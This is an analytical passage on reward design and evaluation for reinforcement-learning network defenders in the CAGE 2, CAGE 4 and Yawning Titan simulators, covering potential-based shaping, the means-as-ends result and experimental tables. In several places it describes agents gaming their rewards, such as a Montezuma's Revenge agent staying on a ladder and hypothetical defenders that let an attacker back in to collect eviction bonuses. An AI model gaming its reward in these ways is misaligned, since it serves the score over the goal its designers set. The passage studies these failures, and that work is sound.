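The theorem is that a policy is best with this extra reward if and only if it is best without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof comes down to a sum in which almost everything cancels. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the total extra reward along any sequence of states:

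$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\bigr) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so only the terms for the first and last states remain in the total. If the process never ends and the potentials are bounded, the last term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's return by the same amount.

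In a 1998 bicycle simulation without this cancellation, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture named after the 1999 paper, reduces the problem to a few positions in a row. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If each position instead has a potential 3 points higher than the one before, moving back subtracts the 3 points that moving forward added. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as with the original rewards.

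Potentials can express an expert's sense of danger. For CAGE 2, a designer might set the potential at 0 while the attacker holds only User 0, −1 once it holds another user host, −3 once it holds an enterprise server and −6 once it holds the operational server. Ignoring discounting, the defender would lose 2 points when the attacker moved from a user host to an enterprise server, and regain them on evicting it from the server. This would penalise the defender early without permanently changing its score. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for each state is the best return achievable from it, which would make learning easy. An expert can't supply that number exactly, but a rough guess doesn't change the goal and may still speed up training.

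CAGE 2 episodes stop after a set number of steps, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. With the potentials above and a discount factor of 0.99, ending a 100-step episode with the operational server lost would subtract an extra 2.2 points from the total reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can change the best policy. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same requirement.

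The other difficulty is that a defender rarely knows the true state of its network. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential under those conditions. The cancellation does not depend on what the defender sees, so a simulator that tracks the attacker could compute the potentials during training, though nothing on a live network could.

### Why a restore penalty is different

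A fixed penalty for restoring a machine cannot be written as a difference of potentials. If an attacker repeatedly compromises a machine and the defender restores it each time, a potential-based reward without discounting adds Φ(infected) − Φ(clean) at each compromise and Φ(clean) − Φ(infected) at each restore, so every round sums to zero for any choice of Φ. The CAGE 2 restore penalty adds −1 each round, which comes to −20 after twenty rounds.

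With discounting, this loop alone does not rule out a potential function for the restore penalty, because a designer could choose two potentials that fit its two steps. The steps in which the machine's state stays the same do rule it out. When the defender waits and a clean machine stays clean, the penalty adds nothing, so (γ − 1)Φ(clean) must be zero, and so must Φ(clean). By the same reasoning, Φ(infected) must be zero because an infected machine can also stay infected. The step from infected to clean would then add nothing, but restoring the machine subtracts 1 point.

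A potential depends only on the state of the network, while the penalty depends on how the defender reached that state. The defender can use either remove or restore to evict an attacker that has not yet gained root access. A potential-based reward would be the same for both actions if they left the network in the same condition. The CAGE 2 reward penalises restore but not remove, which changes which action is better.

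Such a change is right for a penalty that measures lost service, but not for one meant only as a hint. A designer who means a number as a hint should check it against the 1999 theorem by trying to rewrite it as a difference of potentials. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem as showing that an extra reward of any other form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Failing the test therefore does not prove harm in any particular network, but the designer then has to show that the network in question is not such an environment.

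### Rewarding means as ends

Hints often reward the agent for being in a promising position and deduct nothing when it leaves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward of this kind can ruin a policy. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else.

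The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of zero. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal, which has a true reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on needs 102 steps on average for a full round and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer, wanting to encourage progress, scores the instrumental goal at 5 points instead of −1. Under the new reward, always moving on earns about 1.03 points per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 5, so the best policy is to stay there forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment. Any score above about 0.99 has the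 same effect, and that threshold is less than 1% of the reward at the terminal goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state environment. They write V* for the value of a state, meaning how much better than average the future looks from there under the best policy. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from scaling and a constant, it is a weighted average of the two:

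$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

Here β measures the degree of conflation and is greater than 0 and at most 1. However small β is, there are values of M and ε for which the best policy under r̂ is the worst one under r. The proof shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, that means ε below about 0.033 and M above 900.

Experts are a likely source of this error because when they call one situation worse than another, they usually have in mind where it will lead. Marklund and colleagues analyse a standard method that infers rewards from people's choices between short sequences of events. The method assumes that people count only the rewards within each sequence. If people also count the future they expect, and each choice is between two single steps from the same state, then with enough data the method recovers V*, up to a constant, instead of the rewards.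 A designer who asked a security expert to compare compromised machines and fitted penalties to the answers could end up with penalties that already include expected future harm, and train an agent on them as if they covered only immediate harm.

The same map would have been safe as a set of potentials. V*, the reward that does so much damage in the three-state example, is close to the ideal potential that Klassen describes. When V* is used as a potential, it gives the agent points for reaching a promising state and takes them away when the agent leaves, whereas a reward of V* gives the agent points again for every step it stays.

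### Means and ends in network defence

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to small errors of this kind:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states lead to high rewards and are easy to visit often, but their own true reward is well below average.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Collecting the key and finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the agent from earning more points.

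In most network defence simulators, a capable defender can reach its goal often. Each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, which the defender can keep clean or restore quickly, earning the best available reward step after step. It therefore has little reason to settle for a small reward for a lesser result.

If CAGE 2 gave a bonus for each successful restore, the defender could collect it only by letting the attacker gain root access on a user host, for a penalty of at least 0.1 points, and then taking a 1-point penalty for the restore. A bonus below 1.1 points would not make that worthwhile. A bonus for the remove action would be more dangerous, because removing an attacker carries no penalty and, under the formula that Kiely and colleagues give, neither does an attacker without root access. With even a tiny bonus, the defender would score higher by repeatedly letting the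 attacker break in and evicting it than by blocking it with decoys. This would still be far from the worst policy, provided that the defender evicted the attacker each time before it gained root access.

The existing restore penalty is a different problem because it penalises a useful means rather than rewarding it. The theorem about means and ends therefore explains little about defenders trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward. Large errors can also occur without a special environment, as Yawning Titan's reward for idling shows.

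Incident response on a network the attacker has already overrun would be much closer to the three-state example. A clean network might take a long time to reach and be hard to keep, while evicting the intruder from a single machine would be easy to repeat. A defender that earned points for every eviction could therefore score higher by leaving the attacker one machine to return from than by removing the attacker completely. Marklund and colleagues have proved their result only for their own small environment and leave the general case to future work.

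## Measuring a defender by more than its reward

A defender that gamed its reward in this way would probably also score well in evaluation. Researchers usually grade a trained defender by its average return over many test episodes, using the same reward function as in training. Hicks and colleagues point out that this measures only how well the agent has maximised that function. If a restore carries the wrong penalty, the agent learns to exploit the error in training, and the exploit then raises its test score. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target.

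Returns from different reward functions also have no common scale. In one set of Yawning Titan experiments by Bates and colleagues, some agents averaged 100 points per episode and others averaged −647. The two groups had trained on different rewards, so these figures don't show which defended better. Comparing the groups requires a measure independent of both rewards.

### Compromises within a time step

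The measure that Bates and colleagues propose also addresses a timing problem. Yawning Titan normally computes the reward only after both sides have moved. If the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it in the same step, the network is clean again when the reward is computed, and the return is the same as if the attack had failed. On a real network, the intruder would have controlled the machine for a while, perhaps long enough to copy passwords from it.

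Their ground truth score therefore uses two counts of compromised nodes in each step, one taken between the moves and one at the end, and keeps the larger:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\bigl(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\bigr)$$

In their example, the attacker holds three nodes partway through a step and two at the end, so the step's score is 3, whereas an end-of-step count would give 2. An episode's score is the average over all its steps, and lower is better.

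The gap between the two measures is clearest for agents that earned one point for each step that ended with a clean network. When the attacker moved first, these agents averaged a perfect return of 100 over 100 steps, but their ground truth score was 0.9 because the attacker held a node at some point in 90% of the steps.

*Less is more?* explains why no defender could have done better. A defender that moves second can't prevent the attacks, which come in 90% of steps and never fail, but it can evict the attacker before it spreads. At best, the attacker holds one node in the steps with attacks and none in the rest, an average of 0.9 nodes per step. Decoys change this limit only if the defender moves first. They can then block every attack, and the best score becomes 0.

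These agents had therefore learned an excellent defence, but their return was misleading, because an operator who read "100 out of 100" would expect a network free of intruders. Under another of the tested rewards, which subtracted a point only in steps when the attacker held every node, a poor defence could get a perfect score. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, agents trained on this reward averaged a return of 0.0, the highest possible, while the attacker held 9.3 nodes on average across networks of 2 to 50 nodes.

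### The order of moves

Changing who moves first can change the return without changing the quality of the defence. Suppose the defender has no decoys and restores the entry node at the start of every step, and the attacker then retakes it in 90% of steps. The ground truth score is still 0.9, but only a tenth of the steps now end with a clean network, so the expected return under the clean-network reward falls from 100 to 10.

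Real attackers do not take turns with defenders. To approximate this, Bates and colleagues added an order of play they call random. The attacker moves first in every other step, and chance decides whether it moves first in the opening step of an episode. The attacker therefore regularly gets two moves in a row. With decoys available, agents trained on the clean-network reward averaged 6.9 compromised nodes in this setting, compared with 0.9 when the attacker always moved first.

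Each agent was tested under the same order it trained under, so unfamiliarity with the order can't explain the drop. The alternating order is harder to learn and defend against. Testing an agent under an order it didn't train on is a separate check, closer to the sensitivity check that Hicks and colleagues recommend for any simulator that keeps turn-taking.

Published accounts of CAGE 2 differ on the order of moves. Bates and colleagues describe the attacker as moving first, Claypoole and colleagues describe the defender as moving first, and in the Alan Turing Institute's guide both choose at once. Anyone measuring compromises within a step therefore has to check the order in the code.

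### Scores that depend on the code

Bugs in the code can also change a defender's score. In August 2022, after the CAGE 2 competition closed, its maintainers fixed two bugs. One made an exploit fail on two of the user hosts, and the other made the defender's first observation wrongly indicate that the attacker had already scanned every host. In 2023, Bates and colleagues retrained the winning design on the repaired code. Over 100 steps against the B-line attacker, its score fell from −13.76 to −15.99, which means it lost about 16% more points. Against Meander, its score fell only slightly, from −16.6 to −17.0.

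To rule out a mistake in their retraining, the researchers also trained the design on the competition's version of the code and reproduced the published scores. The two fixes together therefore account for the difference, though the test does not show how much each contributed. A new defender that scored −15 on the repaired code would look worse than the published winner despite performing better.

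CAGE 4 has a similar problem with its restore penalty. Its published rules suggest that a restore loses no points if it inconveniences no user. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that the simulator subtracts a point for every restore, a penalty missing from the documentation's reward tables. They tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders with published code and trained models. Restores accounted for 41.4% of the points KEEP lost. KEEP scored 50.89 points below H-MARL Expert, and 40.3 of those points came from its more frequent restores. Without the restore penalty, the same behaviour would have produced a gap of about 10.6 points. Most of the apparent difference in quality therefore depends on how heavily the simulator penalises restores relative to other harms, a weighting that the published tables omit.

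The same penalty can give two identical defences different scores. A restore takes five steps in CAGE 4, and the simulator discards any order the defender receives during that time, but still subtracts a point if the discarded order was a restore. H-MARL Expert normally avoids giving such orders. When Rice and colleagues switched off that safeguard, the simulator carried out the same actions in all 100 test episodes, but the average score fell from −136.43 to −282.41.

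### Bad episodes and unlucky training runs

An average can hide rare disasters, so Bates and colleagues also report the average of the worst 5% of episodes, known as conditional value at risk. For a quantity X where higher is better, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)\bigr]$$

where VaR is the value that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. High ground truth scores are bad, so there they take the highest 5%. With 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent, the figure is the average of its 50 worst.

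In CAGE 2, agents trained on a clean-network reward had fewer compromised hosts on average than agents trained on the standard reward (1.29 against 1.41), but more in the worst 5% of episodes (3.11 against 2.02). An operator who mainly fears a rare catastrophe could reasonably choose the agents trained on the standard reward, despite their worse average.

Luck also affects the results of training, because the same design trained twice from different random starting points can produce very different defenders. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each setting. On the 50-node network with decoys and the alternating order of moves, agents trained on the clean-network reward averaged 26.98 compromised nodes. The best agent averaged 0.94, which shows that a nearly perfect defence was possible, though most training runs did not produce one.

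This spread is measured by taking each run's average reward over the last fifth of training, subtracting the mean μ, dividing by the standard deviation σ, and reporting the range that contains the middle half of the runs. Dividing by σ makes rewards on different scales comparable. But if μ and σ are calculated from the same runs, it also removes the size of the spread, because doubling every run's distance from the mean would not change the result. The average and best scores are easier to interpret.

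Another measure is how much performance fluctuates during training, after removing the general trend. Low fluctuation is useful only if the agent is learning something. *Less is more?* reports no measurable fluctuation for agents penalised only when the whole network fell. But on a 50-node network with the attacker moving first and no decoys, the attacker still held an average of 19.72 nodes against these agents.

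Test scores also depend on chance, because KEEP picks its actions at random from probabilities it has learned, and the official CAGE 4 test fixes the random numbers for the network but not for the defender. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's episodes to its own random choices. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, but only 4.65 points separate the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard. If those entries vary as much as KEEP does, the test can't show which is better. Scores differed more between training runs. Three runs from scratch with different random seeds ended with average scores of −317, −219 and −190.

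### Inspecting what defenders do

None of these statistics measures how a defender behaves. Claypoole and colleagues ran two CAGE 2 entries, the winner Cardiffuni and third-placed Mindrake, for 9,000 episodes each. They recorded the true condition of every host before each of the defender's moves, so they could see what an action had changed. Their results generally agreed with the official ones, but they could not reproduce the exact scores.

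Cardiffuni scored slightly better than Mindrake against both active attackers, but used a different strategy. Mindrake relied on decoys, while Cardiffuni mostly analysed hosts and tried to remove intruders from them. The remove action works only when the attacker has limited access to the host. About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were removes, but removes aimed at a host where the attacker had that limited access made up only 0.26% of its actions, so fewer than one remove in 200 could have worked.

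CAGE 2 has no penalty for a useless remove action, so it scores the same as doing nothing. On a real network, repeatedly killing processes could disturb the people using them. Claypoole and colleagues argue that the penalties for both remove and restore should depend on how many users an action affects.

They also found that 65–70% of restores were on hosts where the attacker had only limited access. A remove would have worked there without the 1-point penalty or the interruption to service. This looks more like a learning failure than a misspecified reward, because the reward already favours remove there. The defenders may also have used restore as the safer choice, since it works at either level of access. In either case, raising the restore penalty would be a poor remedy without first finding out why the agents were not using remove.

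Judging actions this way requires a definition of a correct action. Rice and colleagues found that 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct if "correct" means that the attacker was on the machine just before the restore finished. The figure rises to 71.6% if it is enough that the defender had seen an alert about the machine and had not yet dealt with it. Such an alert gives the defender some evidence for a restore, but the restore may not be needed, because many alerts in CAGE 4 are false alarms caused by ordinary users.

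### The values behind the alternative measures

The ground truth score is independent of the reward used in training, but it still involves a value judgement. It counts every compromised machine as equally bad, so an intruder on an office computer adds as much to the score as one on the server that runs the factory. *Less is more?* acknowledges that nodes would differ in value in practice and gives this as a reason to avoid rewards that compare them, but the ground truth score also compares them by giving them equal weight.

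The ground truth score also gives no weight to lost service. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, the agents with a perfect return of 100 restored a node in all 100 steps, including the ten or so in which the attacker did nothing. Neither their return nor their ground truth score counted this disruption, although a real machine would be unusable if the defender were constantly rebuilding it. A network with every machine switched off would get a perfect score of 0. The score therefore can't show whether a restore penalty is too high, because it treats the correct penalty as zero.

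Other measures state their priorities openly. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, calculate a "resilience drop" from the attacker's successful disruptions of important services:

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j n_j\, c_{ij}$$

In this formula, n_j is the number of times the attacker disrupts service j during a period, c_ij is the harm each disruption does to goal i, and w_i is the importance of that goal. The goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and their weights add up to 1. Mujtaba and colleagues use 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 for each of the others. If each disruption does one unit of harm, ten that only expose data add 6 to the total and ten that only interrupt service add 2, though a hospital might want interruptions to count for more than exposed data.

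An expert can dispute these weights directly, which is an advantage over a plain count of machines. However, the formula includes only disruption by the attacker, so it too ignores service lost when the defender restores machines. Mujtaba and colleagues add an alignment score, the share of steps in which the defender's action serves a chosen goal. To calculate it, someone must first decide which actions serve which goal in each situation.

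The ground truth score also requires knowing which machines the attacker controls, even in the middle of a step, and a defender on a real network lacks that information. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this and say the score is for evaluating agents and designing rewards during training, not for guiding a deployed defender. This is a good answer in a simulator, where the information is available, but it does not justify counting all machines equally or ignoring lost service. Bates and colleagues partly make up for those omissions by also reporting how often their agents used each action and, for CAGE 2, which parts of the network the attacker reached.

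## What defenders trained on the CAGE 2 penalties did

In CAGE 2, a defender has to choose which machines to protect, and the penalties differ by machine. In their 2026 experiments, Bates and colleagues trained some agents on those penalties and others on three simpler rewards, then counted what each group did and what the attacker gained.

They used MiniCAGE, the fast reimplementation of CAGE 2, with B-line as the attacker. The four rewards were:

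- **Standard:** the CAGE 2 formula, with its penalties for lost machines, restores and impact.
- **Clean-network:** +1 for each step in which no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. The attacker's permanent foothold on User 0 evidently doesn't count, or no defender could ever earn the point.
- **Impact-only:** −1 for each step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server.
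- **Combined:** the clean-network and impact-only rewards together.

Only the standard reward penalises restoring. For each reward, the researchers trained 25 agents with PPO for 2.5 million steps each, using a software library's default settings without tuning. They then tested the agents over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

### Restores and takeovers

The table gives averages per episode. A takeover here means that the attacker gained privileged access to a host.

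| | Standard | Clean-network | Impact-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores of user hosts | 16.3 | 62.9 | 6.7 | 62.9 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 57.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Restores of the operational server | 11.9 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| All restores | 85.6 | 66.3 | 28.6 | 75.2 |
| All removes | 3.3 | 15.4 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| All decoys | 5.7 | 7.5 | 15.6 | 7.2 |
| Takeovers of user hosts | 4.2 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 22.2 |
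| Takeovers of enterprise hosts | 21.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Takeovers of the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| Impacts | 0.03 | 0.28 | 4.93 | 2.56 |

Agents trained on the standard CAGE 2 penalties were the only ones that lost points for restoring, yet they restored the most, in about 86 of every 100 steps and mainly on enterprise servers. Agents trained on the clean-network reward restored about 22% less often, and 95% of their restores were on user hosts. They fought the attacker at the entrance to the network, and it seldom got further. The standard agents mostly fought it one subnet later, and it took an enterprise server nearly 22 times per episode.

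Restoring a machine has a disadvantage even when the reward function doesn't penalise it, because the defender can take only one action per step. A clean-network agent that restores the wrong machine may lose the next point by leaving exposed the one that needed restoring. This may be why these agents restored machines somewhat less often, though they still did so in two steps out of three.

The standard agents also made the least use of remove, which carries no penalty. This may be partly because of where they chose to confront the attacker. According to the developers' guide by Emerson and colleagues, remove fails when the service the attacker exploited runs under a root or SYSTEM account. The only service the guide lists for Enterprise 0 runs as root, as does the only one it lists for the operational server, so a defender has to restore either machine once the attacker has reached it.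 Remove works more often on user hosts because some of them run services under accounts with fewer privileges.

The table's takeover counts appear to measure how often the attacker gained control of a machine, not how long it kept control, so a defender that keeps recapturing a server can have a higher count than one that abandons it. Agents trained on the impact-only reward had by far the worst ground truth score, at 2.77, even though they lost enterprise servers only 2.3 times per episode, about a tenth as often as the standard agents. They also lost user hosts 1.1 times per episode. These counts nearly match B-line's route, which passes through one user host and two enterprise servers, so the attacker probably took each machine on the route once and kept it because the defender never took it back.

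### How the penalties could produce this pattern

The relative sizes of the penalties in the standard reward offer a simple explanation. Restoring a user host takes about ten steps to avoid as much penalty as it incurs, while restoring an enterprise server takes one. An agent that learned mainly from the next few rewards would leave compromised user hosts alone and start restoring only once the attacker reached the servers. The attacker could then keep returning to the servers from the user hosts.

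Bates and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that sparse rewards can avoid policies that come from "incorrectly translating human domain insights into numerical rewards". Here the insight was that restoring a computer disrupts its users, but the numerical penalty discouraged defenders from restoring office computers.

Under the clean-network reward, by contrast, an agent stops earning reward as soon as the attacker takes any further host, so it has a strong reason to restore an office computer promptly. But this reward also differs from the standard one in that it treats servers and office computers alike and leaves out impact. The experiment therefore can't show that the restore penalty caused the difference in behaviour. A more direct test would keep the standard reward, change only that penalty or only the penalty for a lost user host, and check whether the restores moved back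 to the user subnet.

The combined reward is the closest test of whether a penalty for disrupting the operational server is enough by itself to draw the defence towards the servers. It includes that penalty, as the standard reward does, but its agents restored user hosts just as often as the clean-network agents did, so the penalty alone is not enough.

### Impacts and worst cases

The standard agents did best on impact, suffering 0.03 impacts per episode, or about one every 33 episodes, compared with one every three or four episodes for the clean-network agents. The other measures don't clearly favour either group.

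| Training reward | Ground truth score | 95% interval | Worst 5% | Standard reward per step, mean | Standard reward per step, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.41 | 1.31–1.51 | 2.02 | −0.99 | −1.09 |
| Clean-network | 1.29 | 1.24–1.34 | 3.11 | −1.37 | −0.97 |
| Impact-only | 2.77 | 2.66–2.87 | 3.64 | −2.25 | −2.04 |
| Combined | 1.35 | 1.23–1.48 | 2.93 | −1.01 | −0.96 |

The clean-network agents had 0.12 fewer compromised machines per step than the standard agents. The two intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two sets of runs are independent, a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the gap between about 0.01 and 0.23, which barely excludes zero. Repeating the experiment with DQN produced a similar gap, 1.48 against 1.57. The advantage is probably real but small. The gap between the combined and standard rewards is too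 small to distinguish from chance.

In the worst cases, however, the clean-network agents did worse than the standard ones under both algorithms. With DQN, the worst 5% averaged 2.97 compromised machines for the clean-network agents and 2.32 for the standard ones. In the summary that accompanies the conference paper, Bates and colleagues describe agents trained on the simplest sparse rewards as more effective and lower in risk, with an advantage that grows with the size and realism of the environment. The MiniCAGE results narrowly support "more effective" and contradict "lower in risk". The advantage was also much smaller in MiniCAGE than in Yawning Titan, the less realistic simulator.

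The takeover and impact counts help explain the bad cases. The clean-network agents lost the operational server only 0.33 times per episode, but suffered 0.85 impacts per loss. The standard agents lost it 8.1 times per episode, but suffered only about one impact per 270 losses. Unlike the standard agents, the clean-network agents had little practice at rescuing the server at the last moment. Their reward also gave them no reason to learn this, because they earn 0 once the attacker holds a single user host, whether or not it goes on to stop the factory.

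Agents trained on the combined reward, which added a penalty for impact, suffered 2.56 impacts per episode, nine times as many as those trained without the penalty. They probably failed to learn the best policy for that reward, since penalising impact is unlikely to make the best policy worse at preventing it. The agents trained only on the impact penalty had the most impacts of all, which also fits a learning failure.

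Whether the bad cases matter in practice depends on which defenders produced them. If only a few of the 25 training runs produced bad defenders, an operator could find them in testing and discard them, but if every defender occasionally fails badly, the operator could only use testing to measure the risk. Bates and colleagues define the worst 5% over test episodes, but refer to the worst 5% of policies when discussing the MiniCAGE results. The clean-network agents' mean under the standard reward is much worse than their median, which suggests a small number of very bad results, but these could have come from a few bad defenders or from occasional failures by all of them.

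### Checking the counts against the scores

The researchers also scored all four groups with the standard reward, so readers can check the published counts against the published scores. Multiplying the mean reward per step by 100 gives the loss per episode. Each restore adds exactly 1 point to that loss, and the rest must come from lost machines and impact. The last column below instead estimates the rest from the counts, using one step's penalty for each takeover and 10 points for each impact.

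| Training reward | Reported loss | Restore penalties | Remainder | Estimate from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99 | 85.6 | 13.4 | 30.6 |
| Clean-network | 137 | 66.3 | 70.7 | 6.5 |
| Impact-only | 225 | 28.6 | 196.4 | 63.2 |
| Combined | 101 | 75.2 | 25.8 | 34.5 |

The last two columns differ for every group. The relative gap is largest for the clean-network agents, whose counts account for only 73 of the 137 points they lost.

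The time the attacker spent on each machine could explain the gap for the impact-only agents. If an attacker holds two enterprise servers for most of an episode, the defender loses well over 100 points, but the takeover count rises by only two.

The same explanation may apply to some of the clean-network agents' episodes, as may the quirk in the code that continues the impact penalty until the defender restores the server. For this quirk alone to explain the gap, each disruption would have to have lasted about 24 steps. That is possible for agents that had hardly ever learned to restore the operational server. But the scripted attackers appear to repeat the impact action, and each repetition during such a disruption would have added to the count of impacts.

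The discrepancy is reversed for the standard agents. They lost servers about 30 times per episode, but the remainder can account for only about 13 steps of penalties for lost servers. More than half of those takeovers must therefore have ended before the simulator calculated the reward. A plausible cause is that a defender that restores almost constantly will often evict an intruder within the same step.

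Another possibility is that the counts and the scores come from different test runs. One version of the paper gives 0.24 and 0.02 impacts per episode in its discussion and 0.28 and 0.03 in its table, so the researchers apparently evaluated the agents more than once. The published tables can't settle the matter, but Bates and colleagues have released their code, and rerunning it would settle the matter if each term of the reward were recorded at every step.

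If the counts and scores do describe the same episodes, the standard agents lost 13.4 points per episode to actual harm, using the standard reward's weights, and the clean-network agents lost 70.7. The standard penalties would then have produced better protection on average, though with more restores. The takeover counts suggest the opposite, with 21.8 enterprise takeovers for the standard agents and 1.3 for the clean-network agents, because they leave out how long each takeover lasted.

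In either case, restoring accounted for about 86% of the points the standard agents lost. Rice and colleagues found an even more extreme example in CAGE 4. They let a simple hand-written rule overrule the trained defender KEEP, and the pair recovered more machines than KEEP did alone. When the rule sent its orders without waiting for earlier actions to finish, the score was 333 points worse, almost entirely because of the restore penalty. When one penalty accounts for so much of the score, the score is a poor measure of how well a defender protected the network.

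### Two explanations for the difference in impacts

Bates and colleagues do not determine why agents trained on sparse rewards suffered more impacts. The agents may have explored too little, which better training settings might fix, or sacrificing the enterprise servers may be the best way to protect the operational server.

There is a problem with the second explanation as an account of the best policy under the standard reward. When the same three researchers retrained the winning CAGE 2 design in 2023, it lost only 15.99 points over 100 steps against B-line. Each restore loses a point, so it can't have restored more than 16 times per episode on average. The standard agents in MiniCAGE lost 99 points, so they were far from the best policy under their own reward. The penalties therefore don't favour restoring enterprise servers 57 times per episode, at least for a learner that finds the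 best policy.

The comparison is inexact for two reasons. The winner's score came from the original simulator, which missed some penalties, so it may be too favourable. Bates and colleagues also describe the winner as PPO combined with a greedy rule for placing decoys, whereas the MiniCAGE agents had to learn everything. But neither reason affects the limit of 16 restores or comes close to explaining a sixfold difference in score.

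Other defenders' results also depended heavily on the method of training. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) reports a defender that searches through possible futures before it acts. In one 100-step test, it lost 13.32 points, while the competition winner's design lost 429. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) compares a new training method with the winner's. The new method quickly settled on a stable policy, while the winner's design was still improving when training stopped.

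The standard agents' median reward was worse than their mean, which is what would happen if a few runs found a much better policy and the rest restored almost everything. Training could easily produce that habit, because restoring a machine at every step loses at most 100 points in restore penalties over an episode, and leaving a single disruption alone for ten steps loses just as many. An agent that starts restoring constantly early in training avoids the worst penalties and may never learn that most of the restores are unnecessary.

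This looks more like a learning failure than proof that the standard reward sets the wrong goal. The exchange rates may have contributed, because they could have steered the agents towards the servers before the agents understood why user hosts matter. They may also misrepresent what the factory needs. But a designer who raised the restore penalty after seeing 57 restores of enterprise servers would be correcting the wrong thing.

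### Deciding which machines to give up

The retrained winner's score doesn't fully rule out the second explanation. A loss of 16 points could include more than one impact per episode, so the winner may have protected the operational server less reliably than the standard agents did. Someone who cared only about impact could still prefer to fight over the enterprise servers.

The standard agents let the attacker take the operational server eight times per episode and almost always recovered it in time. Bates and colleagues consider this strategy untenable in a real network, and CAGE 2's rules make recovery easier than it should be. According to Emerson and colleagues, the defender misses most exploits about 5% of the time but never misses one on the operational server. If the attacker tries to escalate in the same step that the defender restores the machine, the restore takes precedence. The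 operator of a real network can't count on either advantage, or on restoring a machine in a single step.

The strategy also depends on the attacker behaving as expected, and all the MiniCAGE agents were trained and tested against B-line. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues modified the usual attacker to gain full control faster and spend more of its time disrupting services, and the losses of two existing defenders rose about sixfold. An attacker like that would be especially dangerous to a defender that regularly lets it get within one action of the target.

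Even so, the decision whether to give up the enterprise servers belongs to the people who own the factory and the data, not to the researchers. On the published counts, the standard agents avoided 0.25 impacts per episode and allowed 20.5 more takeovers of enterprise servers, or 82 takeovers for each impact avoided. If the enterprise servers hold little of value and a stoppage ruins a day's production, the factory's owner might accept that ratio. If they hold customer records, even one takeover may be unacceptable, because recapturing the server a moment later won't undo the loss of the records. Neither the CAGE 2 formula nor an equal count of machines records what the owners would choose.

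They would also want to know that the standard agents themselves restored the operational server 11.9 times per episode. Each restore interrupts the service the factory depends on. The clean-network agents restored that server 0.4 times per episode. Even if every unexplained point the clean-network agents lost came from the server being out of action, the server would have been disrupted for about seven steps per episode, which is fewer than the interruptions the standard agents caused.

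## When penalties obstruct learning

The MiniCAGE results could mean that the standard penalties set the wrong goal, or that they set a reasonable goal that is hard to learn. One way to isolate the second problem is to change a reward function without changing its best policy. If the trained defenders get worse, the goal can't be the cause.

### Rescaling the CAGE 2 penalties

Bates and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2023, training the design that won the CAGE 2 competition on four versions of the penalties. The defender learned from the altered reward, but the researchers scored it on the original reward, which the simulator also recorded at every step. For each version and each attacker, they trained 15 defenders from scratch for 75,000 episodes each, then tested them over 1,000 episodes. The scores below are for episodes of 100 steps.

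| Training penalties | Values | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.1, −1, −10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Divided by ten | −0.01, −0.1, −1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Multiplied by ten | −1, −10, −100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Scaled unevenly | −0.1, −10, −100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

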